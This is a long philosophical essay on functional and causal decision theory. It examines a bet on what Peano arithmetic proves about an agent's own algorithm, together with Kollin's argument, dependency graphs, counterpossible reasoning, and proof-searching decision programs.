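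Gallow also has to justify leaving out an arrow from the agent's choice to whether a miracle occurs, and does so with a general test. One variable influences another only if its value settles the other's value across all the possibilities that are not too different from the actual one. If these possibilities include small miracles, as on Lewis's view, then some of those where she takes *a* contain a miracle, while the actual world, where she also takes *a*, does not. Her choice therefore doesn't settle whether there is one. If instead the past varies and the laws hold, as on Dorr's view, then none of the relevant possibilities contains a miracle, whatever she chooses, so her choice makes no difference. On both views, her choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, so the model should not have the arrow.

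On Gallow's theory, then, it is false that a law would have been broken if she had chosen differently, and also false that the universe would have begun differently. But in a deterministic world, she could not have chosen differently unless one of these had happened. Schwarz discusses the theory in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.

Schwarz considered a similar idea in 2014 and raised a difficulty with it. The idea treats L and the past together as a fixed state, and says that denying L in this state would lead to a false signal, even though the state entails that the agent affirms L. But if she denied L while L was still true and the past was still the same, a contradiction would be true. CDT tells the agent to weigh the values of outcomes, and it is unclear what value a contradictory outcome has. If she leaves something out to avoid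 the contradiction, the outcome is incomplete, and she needs a rule for what to leave out. An FDT agent who supposes that her algorithm returns something it doesn't return needs a similar rule for arithmetic.

By 2021 Schwarz had come to prefer a more modest answer, which is that supposing an act may be undefined for propositions like those in Ahmed's two bets. CDT would then give no advice about either bet. This avoids all the bad recommendations, but it means there is no fact about whether an agent with excellent evidence for a theory should affirm it when asked.

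## What does functional decision theory do with a bet on what arithmetic proves?

Ahmed's bet on the past works against CDT because a CDT agent holds the past fixed. An FDT agent varies a fact of arithmetic when she deliberates, so the matching bet for her should be about arithmetic. *Betting on Logic* describes such a bet, with the same payoffs as Ahmed's but about PA instead of the past.

### The bet and who wins it

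Readers of the post discuss a case in which an agent must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is the claim that PA proves that her decision algorithm, given this choice as input, returns "Bet 2", and we assume that she does whatever the algorithm returns. As in Suzie's case, Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false.

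If the algorithm returns Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, because PA proves the output of every program that halts. If it returns Bet 1, PA proves that too, and if PA is consistent it does not also prove the opposite, so P is false and she loses $1. People who take Bet 2 therefore finish $2 ahead of people who take Bet 1, and nobody wins or loses $10.

One participant in the discussion cautions that if PA is consistent, it can't prove every true sentence of arithmetic, as Gödel showed. But PA does prove every true claim that a program halts with a certain output, and "her algorithm returns Bet 2" is such a claim. Without that guarantee, she might take Bet 2 and lose $10 because PA couldn't prove that her algorithm returns it. So as long as PA is consistent, P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2.

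An EDT agent takes Bet 2, because learning that she had taken it would lead her to conclude that P was true. A CDT agent takes Bet 1 and loses her dollar. Her act has no effect on arithmetic, so she gives P the same probability whichever bet she imagines taking. Several readers of the post expected an FDT agent to take Bet 2 as well. One called the case almost the same as Newcomb's problem, and another thought it an easy illustration of why FDT is better than CDT, since a CDT agent ignores the link between her algorithm and P.

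### Kollin's argument for Bet 1

Sylvester Kollin argues that FDT recommends Bet 1. Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as structurally similar to CDT, but corrected to account for logical dependencies as well as causal ones. In Ahmed's problems, a CDT agent treats history and the laws as out of her control. An FDT agent should treat whatever is upstream of her algorithm the same way, and it is hard to think of anything further upstream than the Peano axioms. Kollin reasons that if she holds the axioms fixed, she also holds P fixed. Bet 1 is then better by $9 whether P is true or false, so she takes it and is certain to lose $1.

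Kollin grants that taking Bet 1 would be excellent evidence that P is false. But an FDT agent doesn't choose acts for the evidence they provide, which is why she refuses to pay when she gets the termite letter. Someone who objects that the agent *knows* she will lose if she takes Bet 1 has given only an EDT agent's reason for preferring Bet 2. To defend FDT, the objector has to show that P depends on the algorithm's output in the sense relevant to FDT.

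A sure loss is a bigger problem for FDT than for CDT. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares want to judge the rationality of behaviour patterns by how much they benefit the agent. They criticise CDT because its followers leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000. A causal decision theorist can reply that the situation rewards irrational people. FDT's supporters have rejected that reply, so they can hardly use it when their own agent ends up poorer.

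### What stays constant when the output switches

One reader answers Kollin by working through a switch from Bet 2 to Bet 1. The agent is planning to take Bet 2, PA proves that she will, and she expects to win $1. If her algorithm's output were Bet 1 instead, PA would no longer prove that she takes Bet 2, so P would be false and she would expect to lose $1. The switch would make her worse off, so the reader doesn't see how Bet 1 could dominate.

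Kollin compares the two bets while holding the truth of P fixed. If P is true, Bet 1 pays $10 and Bet 2 pays $1. If P is false, Bet 1 costs her $1 and Bet 2 costs her $10. The reader instead compares gaining $1, when she takes Bet 2 and P is true, with losing $1, when she takes Bet 1 and P is false.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition, one act dominates another if switching the algorithm's output from the second to the first is sometimes better and never worse, "holding constant all relevant subjunctive dependencies". An FDT agent never takes an act that is dominated in this sense. Part of the discussion is about what "holding constant" means. If it means that P keeps its truth value, Bet 1 dominates. If it means that the relation between the output and P stays in place, then P changes when the output does, and Bet 2 is better.

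The second reading has to be the right one, because the first gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. The first would hold the prediction fixed while the agent switched from one box to two, so two-boxing would dominate and FDT agents would take a dominated act whenever they took one box. But the second reading doesn't settle the bet, since it applies only if P depends on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares say that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and that dominance therefore can't be a neutral test between theories.

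### Two graphs that differ by one arrow

On Kollin's view, the dependency graph has the Peano axioms at the top, with one arrow to the algorithm's output and another to P. A third arrow runs from the output to the agent's act, and the act and P each have an arrow to the payoff. No path leads from the output to P, so P keeps its probability whichever output the agent supposes.

The rival view keeps the same graph but adds an arrow from the output to P. One participant in the discussion describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the agent sets a single logical node upstream of both her action and PA's proofs about it. No setting of that node makes her take Bet 1 while PA proves that she takes Bet 2, so she never considers that case.

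Suppose she starts out 90% confident that her algorithm returns Bet 2, and so 90% confident of P. On Kollin's graph, Bet 1 is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $1 = $8.90. The other values follow in the same way:

| | Value of Bet 1 | Value of Bet 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow from the output to P | $8.90 | −$0.10 | Bet 1 |
| Arrow from the output to P | −$1 | $1 | Bet 2 |

An agent who isn't sure which graph is right might average their results, weighted by her confidence in each. Bet 1 is ahead by $9 on the first graph and Bet 2 by $2 on the second, so she would take Bet 2 only if she were more than 9/11 (about 82%) confident in the second graph, which has the arrow.

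No arrow leads into the axioms on either graph, so they are upstream on both. A defender of FDT can therefore agree with Kollin about the axioms and still recommend Bet 2. Another participant has this in mind when granting that the axioms are upstream but insisting that what they prove about a particular function is not.

A possible reason to draw the extra arrow comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, for which Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar arrow. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the players run the same algorithm, a single node for that algorithm determines both acts. An agent who supposes that she defects must suppose that her opponent defects too, because otherwise she breaks a logical connection that holds in the real situation. She therefore cooperates.

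PA's proof about the agent partly resembles the opponent. The most direct proof of what an algorithm returns is a step-by-step record of its run, and anyone who writes out or checks that record computes the function again, like the second calculator on the far side of the globe. But subjunctive dependence relates a function to the *physical systems* that compute it, and P would be true or false even if nobody ever wrote a proof down. The definition doesn't specify whether one mathematical fact can depend on another in the same way. The participant who describes the single node also observes that people who use FDT place such nodes by common sense, without a systematic method.

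Some independent evidence suggests that Kollin's graph is missing an arrow. When two nodes are connected only through a common cause, someone who already knows the state of that cause learns nothing about one node from the other. For example, if a storm is the only link between a power cut and a wet street, and we know how bad the storm was, we learn nothing more about the street from hearing about the power cut. *Operationalizing FDT* (Vivek Hebbar, 2026) proposes that graphs of logical facts should obey the same rule.

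On Kollin's graph, the axioms are the only common cause of the output and P. But the agent already knows the axioms, just not what follows from them. If she learned that her algorithm returned Bet 1, her probability for P would drop from 90% to nearly zero, even though she would have learned nothing new about the axioms. By Hebbar's rule, there must be some further connection between the output and P.

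The rule doesn't determine the direction of that connection. If the algorithm returns Bet 2 *because* PA proves that it does, then P is upstream of the output and the agent takes Bet 1. In Hebbar's example, the direction favours FDT because the fact that an algorithm one-boxes causes the predictor to fill the box, not the reverse. It seems similarly natural to say that PA proves 6288 + 1048 = 7336 because that is what the numbers add up to. But this is an intuition about explanation, and someone who thinks of arithmetic as whatever follows from the axioms may have the opposite one.

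### A different output or a different algorithm?

Some of Kollin's critics would avoid the question by suggesting that when the agent imagines taking Bet 1, she is imagining that she runs a different algorithm. Let f be an algorithm that returns Bet 2 and g one that returns Bet 1. PA proves both of these facts. In the world where she runs f, PA proves that she takes Bet 2, and in the world where she runs g, PA proves that she takes Bet 1. Both worlds are possible, and PA has the same theorems in each.

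This works only if P refers to the algorithm by description, as "whatever algorithm the agent runs". If P instead refers to f by its code, for example as program number 4,817, then that program returns Bet 2 whoever runs it. When an agent who runs f imagines running g, P is still true in the situation she imagines, and she expects to win $10 with Bet 1. The phrase "PA proves that you take Bet 2" could mean either version of P, much as "the actual laws" could mean either of two propositions in Schwarz's discussion of Ahmed.

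The suggestion also changes FDT into a different theory. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask which output of her function would be best, not which function it would be best to have. These questions have different answers when she plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of herself. Suppose both players run an algorithm that cooperates. If she imagines running another algorithm while the copy keeps the old one, the copy still cooperates, and she does better by defecting. To get the result that Soares and Fallenstein want, she has to suppose the shared algorithm returns a different output everywhere it runs.

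She has to do the same with program number 4,817 to take Bet 2 when P refers to the program by its code. A defender of FDT therefore needs impossible suppositions for this version of the bet and for the cases that first made FDT attractive, but not for the other version.

### A machine that searches for the proof

Schwarz objected that if Billy settles Ahmed's bet by watching Suzie's hand, Suzie is really betting on her hand. The same objection applies here if a bookmaker watches which bet the agent takes and infers what PA must prove. A CDT agent could then take Bet 2.

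A machine could settle the bet by searching through derivations from the Peano axioms, shortest first, until it finds one that proves what the agent's algorithm returns. Such a derivation exists, so the machine will stop, and if the axioms are consistent, the result it proves is correct. A proof that the algorithm returns Bet 1 is enough to establish that P is false, so this doesn't require an endless search. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but we can imagine a machine fast enough to finish it.

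Suppose the machine finished yesterday and its printed result is now in a sealed envelope. A CDT agent treats the envelope like box B and takes Bet 1. An FDT agent who puts P upstream of her output must also put the envelope upstream, because the printout only reports P, so she takes Bet 1 too.

Holding PA's theorems fixed also has an awkward consequence in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she finds a proof in PA that the agent's algorithm returns one-boxing. An FDT agent who holds PA's theorems fixed will also hold this prediction fixed, take both boxes and leave with $1,000. If the predictor instead ran the algorithm and noted its output, the same agent would take one box and leave with $1,000,000. The two predictors always make the same forecast, so it would be very odd for the agent to treat them differently.

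This seems to be the best reason for an FDT agent to draw the arrow from the output to P. It won't persuade someone who already thinks FDT is mistaken, and Kollin could take it as showing that the trouble with the bet also arises in Newcomb's problem. But anyone who wants FDT to one-box against every accurate predictor, however it works, can't accept Kollin's graph.

The choice is harder if the agent opens the envelope before choosing. Suppose she reads in the printout that PA proves she takes Bet 2, and suppose the bookmaker will pay according to that printout. Bet 1 now seems to offer $10 and Bet 2 only $1. Even with the arrow in place, she has to decide how to use what she has read.

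Hebbar distinguishes two ways of setting a node. The agent can cut the arrows into it and give it a new value while keeping everything she has observed, or she can first forget what she has observed about anything downstream of it. Both methods give the same answer in an ordinary causal graph, because everything downstream of her act is in the future and she can't have observed it yet. But in a graph of logical facts, she may already have observed something downstream, so the two methods can give different answers.

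Hebbar's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once in town. The rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the payment costs 1. A traveller who remembers that he is already in town has no reason to pay. One who forgets this compares 999 for paying with 0 for not paying, and pays. Similarly, an agent who remembers what she read in the envelope expects $10 from Bet 1, while one who forgets it compares −$1 for Bet 1 with $1 for Bet 2 and takes Bet 2. A machine that works properly never gives that printout to an agent who would respond to it by taking Bet 1.

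### From fixed axioms to fixed theorems

Kollin and the critics can agree that the axioms stay the same whichever output the agent supposes. They disagree about whether *what the axioms prove* also stays the same, and Kollin's argument works only if it does.

Ahmed's bet on the past doesn't need a step of this kind. In that bet, P is a claim about the world in 10 million BC, so an agent who holds that state of the world fixed already holds P fixed. In the arithmetical bet, P is a claim about what follows from the axioms, and an agent can be certain of every axiom and still be unsure about P.

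If everything that follows from the axioms were fixed, her algorithm's output would be fixed too, and she would have no alternative to consider. Kollin therefore has to let the output vary while holding fixed the claim that PA proves it, although each is true exactly when the other is. Someone who intervenes on a graph likewise always lets one node and whatever is downstream of it vary while holding the rest fixed. But this precedent doesn't show that P should stay fixed, because the dispute is about whether P is downstream of the output.

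The defence of Bet 2 resembles Dorr's defence of CDT, which lets the past vary with the act. *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, by Schwarz, reports Ahmed's objection that Dorr's version relies on non-causal dependence. That objection has little force against FDT, because its supporters already accept non-causal dependence when they let a prediction depend on an algorithm.

A different difficulty is that a valid derivation connects the axioms to each theorem. If the agent supposes that the axioms hold but a theorem is false, some step of the derivation must fail in the supposed situation, and the agent needs to know which one. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay about the hypothetical worlds that FDT agents consider, points out that nobody has yet given FDT an axiomatic formal system. Checking whether one of those worlds is consistent would also require strictly separating what is true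 in that world from what is true in actual mathematics.

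## Can the axioms stay fixed while the algorithm's output is supposed different?

Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337, one more than the actual sum, and that every Peano axiom still held. The two addition axioms still give 7336, by the same 1,048 steps as before, so 7336 = 7337. Different numbers have different successors, so we can take one successor off each side and get 7335 = 7336. Repeating this 7,335 more times gives 0 = 1. But 1 is the successor of zero, so this contradicts the axiom that zero is not the successor of any number.

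If 0 = 1, then every number is 0, because any number times 1 is itself and any number times 0 is 0. A prize of $1,000,000 would then be the same as no prize. More generally, every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic, including sentences that have nothing to do with numbers.

For a decision algorithm, the contradiction takes fewer steps to derive. Let f be an algorithm that returns 2 when it faces the bet on what PA proves, where 1 stands for Bet 1 and 2 for Bet 2. PA proves that f returns 2 and that f has only one output for this input. If we keep the axioms and suppose that f returns 1, then 1 = 2, and removing one successor from each side gives 0 = 1.

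An agent who is still deliberating may not notice this if she hasn't worked out what f returns. But it would be odd if FDT gave her good advice only until she worked that out.

### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

One of Schwarz's criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, published in *On Functional Decision Theory*, starts from proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. The result would be prime, and it would be larger than the largest prime. Mathematicians accept these "would" claims because they follow from the supposition, even when they lead to an open contradiction.

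If an FDT agent's suppositions work like this, FDT has a problem. Suppose it in fact recommends one-boxing. The claim that it recommends two-boxing is then a mathematical falsehood, from which everything follows. So if FDT did recommend two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also hold a million dollars, and the agent couldn't put a value on two-boxing.

Some philosophers, most famously Timothy Williamson, accept that all counterpossibles are true. Berto, French and colleagues (2017) argue against this view in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*. One of their examples is the claim that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared. Squaring the circle is impossible, but the claim seems plainly false, since the children wouldn't have known.

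To call it false, Berto and colleagues give up the principle, also rejected by Gallow, that whatever follows from what would be true would also be true. But they give it up only for impossible suppositions. Proofs by contradiction still work, because the last step only requires that if B would be true if A were true, and B is not true, then A is not true.

Williamson thinks that we can't sustain our judgements about such cases once we think them through. Another paper titled *Williamson on counterpossibles* quotes his argument. Someone answered "11" when asked for 5 + 7, but believes he answered "13". It seems false that he would have got the sum right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, Williamson replies, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. So if he had given 0 right answers, he would have given 1.

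This is the derivation from 7337 again, and it persuades only someone who thinks that each step still holds under the supposition. Most people don't seem to reason that way. In an experiment reported in *Counterpossibles in Science* (McCloone, Grützner and Stuart, 2022), participants consistently judged one conditional of this kind true and another false. They explained their answers by the mathematical connection between the two halves of the conditional, and it made no difference whether they thought the "if" half was possible. This result counts against the claim that ordinary speakers treat all counterpossibles alike, but it doesn't show which steps an FDT agent should keep.

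Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison helps an agent who doesn't yet know what her algorithm returns, because she, like a mathematician unsure about a conjecture, is supposing something that may be true for all she knows. But once she has finished the calculation, she has to suppose something she can refute.

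*Contaminated Worlds Theory* proposes using the contradictions. If everything is provable in the situations where FDT recommends something it doesn't actually recommend, the agent could look for those situations and rule them out, leaving only what FDT does recommend. But this test can't help her choose, because supposing that an algorithm has the output it actually has never leads to a contradiction. An algorithm that returns Bet 1 and loses a dollar would pass, and so would one that returns Bet 2.

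### Certain of the axioms and of a falsehood

Schwarz's other objection is about probabilities. Let A be the conjunction of the axioms used to prove that f does not return Bet 1. (A proof is finite, so it uses finitely many.) Let T be the theorem itself, that f does not return Bet 1. Let Q(X) be the probability the agent gives to X on the supposition that f *does* return Bet 1. She accepts the supposition, and Schwarz assumes that she remains certain of elementary mathematics, since all bets are off if she starts to doubt whether 0 = 1. So

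Q(A) = 1 and Q(not T) = 1.

If one sentence entails another, a classical probability function assigns the second at least as high a probability as the first. A entails T, so Q(T) ≥ Q(A) = 1. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so Q(T) = 1 − Q(not T) = 0. No function satisfies both, so Q is not a classical probability function.

Small doubts about the axioms wouldn't be enough to make Q classical, because the agent must be certain, on the supposition, that at least one of the axioms in A is false. The derivation from 7337 uses four axioms, two about addition and two about successors. The probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 1, so at least one of the four can be at most 75% likely.

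An agent who is certain of the axioms but hasn't yet worked out whether T is true already departs from classical probability. Garrabrant and colleagues' method is for such agents, but it moves towards certainty about whatever PA proves. An FDT agent, however, has to suppose that T is false even if she has checked a proof of T.

The objection matters for FDT's foundations because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a representation theorem by James Joyce. According to the theorem, an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if her preferences and beliefs under various suppositions meet certain conditions. Joyce left open what kind of supposition the agent should use. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT differs from CDT only on this point, and that the theorem therefore covers FDT as well.

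Schwarz doubts that it does, because the theorem requires her probabilities to stay coherent when she supposes something, and Q is not coherent. The theorem also requires an option to be certain on the supposition used to evaluate it, and FDT seems to violate this too. In Schwarz's example, Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion, and FDT recommends that he refuse to pay. If he supposes that FDT recommends refusing, then Stormy has probably foreseen this and not blackmailed him, so he has nothing to refuse.

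Without the theorem, Yudkowsky and Soares can still tell agents to maximise expected utility, but they lose a general argument for doing so. Incoherence can also give one option two values. Suppose an agent has seen the derivation in PA that f returns Bet 2, and is certain of both the derivation and the truth of the axioms. She now supposes that f returns Bet 1. If she relies on the derivation, P is true and Bet 1 wins $10. If she relies on the axioms being true, PA proves nothing false, so it doesn't prove that f returns Bet 2, and Bet 1 loses $1.

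### If the axioms are beyond her control, is the output?

A critic could go further than Schwarz and argue that nobody controls whether f returns Bet 2, because nobody controls the Peano axioms and the axioms entail that it does. FDT would then require the agent to choose something that isn't up to her. The consequence argument in the free will literature is the physical version of this argument, with the past and the laws of nature in place of the axioms.

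The axioms determine what f returns, but not who runs it. To show that the agent's act isn't up to her, the argument also needs the premise that she has no control over whether she runs f. If we grant that premise, nothing she does is up to her, and the argument counts equally against a CDT agent whose brain or processor computes her choices. If we don't, her act may be up to her even though f's output isn't.

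The argument also assumes that if something is beyond her control, so is everything it entails. Schwarz denies this for the past and the laws together. An untossed coin is an everyday exception. She can't make it land heads at will, so it isn't up to her that it doesn't land heads, and the same is true of tails. If a tossed coin always lands heads or tails, these two facts entail that she doesn't toss it, which is up to her. The example is only of limited help with arithmetic, because it involves two facts that are separately beyond her control, whereas the axioms are beyond her control even when taken together.

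FDT's supporters have another reason to reject the assumption. If it were correct, it would also work in reverse, so an agent who controlled what f returns would control whether the axioms were true. Anyone who thinks that her output is up to her, and that arithmetic isn't, has to say that control over the output need not extend to the axioms.

An agent doesn't have to be able to change arithmetic to reason about what would follow if her algorithm's output were different. In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) point out that nobody can make 17 composite to see what happens, but nobody can change the past either, and we still work out what would have happened if it had been different. The agent does have to decide what else to suppose is different along with the output.

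### Letting an axiom fail

Baron and colleagues want to show how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. Some North American cicadas have 13-year life cycles. The usual explanation is that 13 is prime, so the cicadas rarely emerge at the same time as predators whose numbers peak every few years. Baron and colleagues' account requires that if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. To evaluate this, they suppose that 2 × 6 = 13.

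They think people derive 0 = 1 because they hold the wrong fact fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot, and we ask what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. We drop the fact that he wore the green one, so we don't conclude that the blue jacket would have been green. Similarly, someone who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 should drop the fact that it is 7336.

They make the change and check for a contradiction. If they find one, they hold a little less fixed and try again, stopping when they have kept as much arithmetic as they consistently can. In the cicada example, they replace multiplication with a function called multiplication*, which gives 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise agrees with multiplication.

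We can treat the calculators' sum in the same way. Let addition* agree with addition everywhere except that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. The axiom that x plus the successor of y is the successor of x + y now fails in two places. Since 6288 + 1047 is still 7335, the axiom requires 6288 + 1048 to be 7336, but it is 7337. The axiom then requires 6288 + 1049 to be 7338, but it is still 7337. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* observes that an addition of this kind is no longer commutative or associative. Addition* is not commutative, for example, because 1048 + 6288 is still 7336.

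But 6288 is also 6 × 1048. By the multiplication axiom, 7 × 1048 is 6 × 1048 plus 1048, which is the sum we have just changed. Either the multiplication axiom fails too, or 7 × 1048 becomes 7337 and every later multiple of 1048 is also one too high.

Baron and colleagues accept that the repairs might go on forever, but think we need to deal only with those that matter to the question. When we ask whether a bottle would have broken had nobody thrown a rock at it, we don't trace the missing throw back to the big bang. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, replies that varying whether someone throws a rock is entirely different from varying whether 13 is prime, and that the mathematical case offers no clear way to escape contradiction. Kasirzadeh also reports a later version of the procedure, from 2020, that keeps as much "upstream mathematics" fixed as is consistent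 with the change. If the Peano axioms are the most upstream part of arithmetic, the agent can't keep all of them fixed.

The agent may also no longer be reasoning about the natural numbers. According to *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, changing the factors of 13 changes the structure of the numbers, so the conditional is no longer about the natural numbers. An FDT agent might accept this if it gave her a usable hypothetical situation. But her own algorithm is a harder case than the cicadas, because it shares its arithmetic with everything else she reasons about. Suppose f calculates that Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, and returns the bet with the larger number. One way for f to return Bet 1 would be for −1 to be larger than 1, but then losing a dollar would be better than winning one.

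The failure of an axiom also doesn't by itself change what PA proves. A derivation remains valid even if its axioms are false. If addition had worked differently, PA would have been a false theory of addition with the same theorems. P would still be true, and an agent who supposed that f returned Bet 1 would expect to win $10. To get the result that FDT's defenders want, she would also have to suppose that the arithmetic of derivations was different.

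### Keeping the axioms and blocking some consequences

An agent can instead keep every axiom but refuse to draw some of the conclusions. Berto and colleagues take this approach to impossible suppositions in general, using "impossible worlds" where a sentence can be true even if its consequences are not.

In *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, Huang and Wen (2026) divide impossibilities into two kinds. The first kind changes something essential to a thing but leaves classical logic in place. For example, gold necessarily has the atomic number 79, but if we suppose that it had the number 50, we can still infer that it would be a metal. The second kind includes outright contradictions, which are true only in what they call anti-logical worlds, where nothing constrains which sentences are true together. "A" can be true in such a world while "A or B" is false.

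Huang and Wen don't discuss Peano arithmetic, but their division shows how much an agent gives up by keeping all the axioms. The claim that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 is not a logical contradiction, since logic alone doesn't determine what the plus sign means. If the agent drops an axiom, the claim can be true where classical logic still holds, as with gold. If she keeps every axiom, it can be true only in an anti-logical world. In that world, she might not take Bet 1 even if f returns Bet 1 and she does whatever f returns. FDT relies on inferring her action from f's output, and in Newcomb's problem it also relies on inferring the prediction from her output.

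She could try to block only the inferences that cause trouble. But the calculators' sum uses the second addition axiom 1,048 times, and she could block any one of those uses. If she blocks the last, 6288 + 1047 is still 7335 and only the final sum changes, to 7337. If she blocks the first, 6288 + 1 becomes 6290, and every later sum is also one too high, including 6288 + 1048. Both choices give the 7337 she wanted, but with different intermediate sums. In both, she affirms the axiom for all numbers while refusing to apply it to a particular pair.

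Which step she blocks also decides which bet looks better. PA proves that f returns Bet 2, and if the axioms are true, then what PA proves is true. If she blocks the inference from "PA proves it" to "it is true", P stays true and Bet 1 looks better. If she also supposes that PA proves something else about f, P is false and Bet 2 looks better. Keeping the axioms doesn't favour either option.

This repair answers the objection from proofs by contradiction, but not the one from probability, because the agent is still certain of A and of the negation of T. She can only reply that suppositions don't have to be coherent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers loosening the relationship with logic in this way, but instead looks for solutions that fully respect logic, where a sentence gets probability 1 once the agent has proved it.

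### Supposing a different algorithm

The remaining repair, which some of Kollin's critics suggested, leaves arithmetic alone. The algorithm f returns Bet 2 in every situation the agent considers, and what varies is whether she runs f. Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares don't have her suppose something about herself instead, namely that she is the sort of person who would pick a given option. That may be false, but it isn't impossible, because some possible agents do pick it. If she supposes that she is the kind of agent who chooses Bet 1, then

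Q(f returns Bet 2) = 1 and Q(I run f) = 0.

She stays certain of every theorem, and neither of Schwarz's objections applies.

The change affects what an agent should do. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have them. If he supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, his father's choice can stay as it was, and he does better without them.

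Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar substitution, which they call FDT′. An agent following FDT′ would go through a list of other decision functions, ask how well she would do running each one, and copy the best. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted her actual function, d. If she imagines running another function while the predictor still predicts d, she loses the match between prediction and act. To restore it, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like the other function, which is another impossible supposition.

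This objection overlooks predictors who study the particular agent in front of them. If the agent had run a different function, such a predictor would have studied that one, which requires nothing impossible. The objection is stronger when the agent's makeup has no causal influence on the other system. An alien on the far side of the universe that had independently arrived at d would still run d, whatever the agent ran.

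Chris Leong tries to cover both kinds of case in an online post, *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. Leong calls a hypothetical situation a "raw counterfactual" if it is fully consistent. CDT doesn't use raw counterfactuals. When a CDT agent who is going to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma imagines cooperating, she imagines someone who is the defecting kind until the decision and then magically cooperates. FDT removes some of the inconsistency by changing the linked decisions too, but it still supposes that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a. Leong would instead replace f with an otherwise similar function, f′, that does return b, and would do so in every process linked to the agent's decision. The alien would then run f′ as well.

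This makes the situation consistent, but Leong doesn't say how similar f′ must be to f, or how to find the linked processes. The second gap is large because, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, a copy of the agent's algorithm may be written in another programming language or otherwise hidden, and other algorithms may correlate with it without referring to it. So the agent still needs to know what depends on f before she can make the substitution.

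The agent also has to forget some of what she knows. Leong considers a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. An agent who sees a million in box B can infer that she will take only that box, so only one choice is consistent with what she sees. To compare the choices, Leong removes the agent's knowledge of her decision and of the full box. One-boxing then does better, because one-boxers see a million and get it, while two-boxers see an empty box and get $1,000.

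It isn't always obvious how much to erase. Suppose one-boxers will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxers between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how she decides, she can't tell what one-boxers end up with, because some will take the $1,000 and others the $2,000. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies that cover all three decisions. Leong also thinks that if no erasure produces consistent alternatives, the agent doesn't have a decision problem.

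In the bet on arithmetic, Leong's method favours Bet 2 as long as P is about whatever algorithm the agent runs. If P instead names program number 4,817 by its code, the method would have to count a theorem as a process linked to the agent's decision. But a theorem about program 4,817 doesn't run anything, and replacing that program with another gives a different theorem.

### Changed laws, small miracles and a changed past

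These repairs resemble the ways of imagining a different act in a deterministic world. Letting an axiom fail is like supposing different laws of nature. Keeping the axioms but blocking a step is like supposing a small miracle, an exception that leaves everything else in order. Supposing a different algorithm is like supposing a different past. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the reasoning for supposing a different past: everything in the real world led to the agent's act, so if she had acted otherwise, the world must already have been different.

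The comparison with laws is weaker than it looks, because a world with different laws is possible. Planets that obeyed an inverse-cube law of gravity would still be planets, but it is much less clear that things that obeyed addition* would still be numbers.

Small miracles fit worse. Lewis places the miracle just before the act because this keeps nearly all of history the same. The 1,048 steps of a sum are ordered on the page but not in time, so there is no reason to prefer a late exception to an early one. A law that a miracle breaks is also false in the world where the miracle happens, whereas the agent who blocks a step still affirms the axiom without exception. In this respect addition*, which breaks an axiom in two places, is more like a small miracle than the second repair is. The closest physical analogue of the second repair is Gallow's theory, which keeps the past and the laws but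 gives up closure.

The best of these comparisons is between a different algorithm and a different past. In both cases, the agent varies a contingent fact and keeps the general principles fixed. But a change in the past affects other people only causally. If the agent had been built differently, a predictor who examined her would have found something different, but the alien who arrived at the same algorithm independently would have been unaffected. FDT's supporters want the alien's choice to vary with hers, which no difference in her own past would cause.

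## Can an agent's choice bear on whether arithmetic is consistent?

An FDT agent needs to know what else would be true if her algorithm returned something different. One simple way to find out is to check what PA proves. If PA proves "if her algorithm returns Bet 2, she wins $1", she concludes that Bet 2 would win her $1. She then needs no graph and doesn't have to choose an axiom to drop. Researchers have studied programs that decide this way, and in certain situations these programs treat their own acts as bearing on whether PA is consistent.

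### Programs that search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a program of this kind. It is a version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is closely related to FDT. The program has a description of its own code and its environment. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff and each act, it checks whether PA proves the sentence "if I do this act, I get this payoff", and it does the first act for which PA proves the sentence. If PA proves none of these sentences, the program does a default act.

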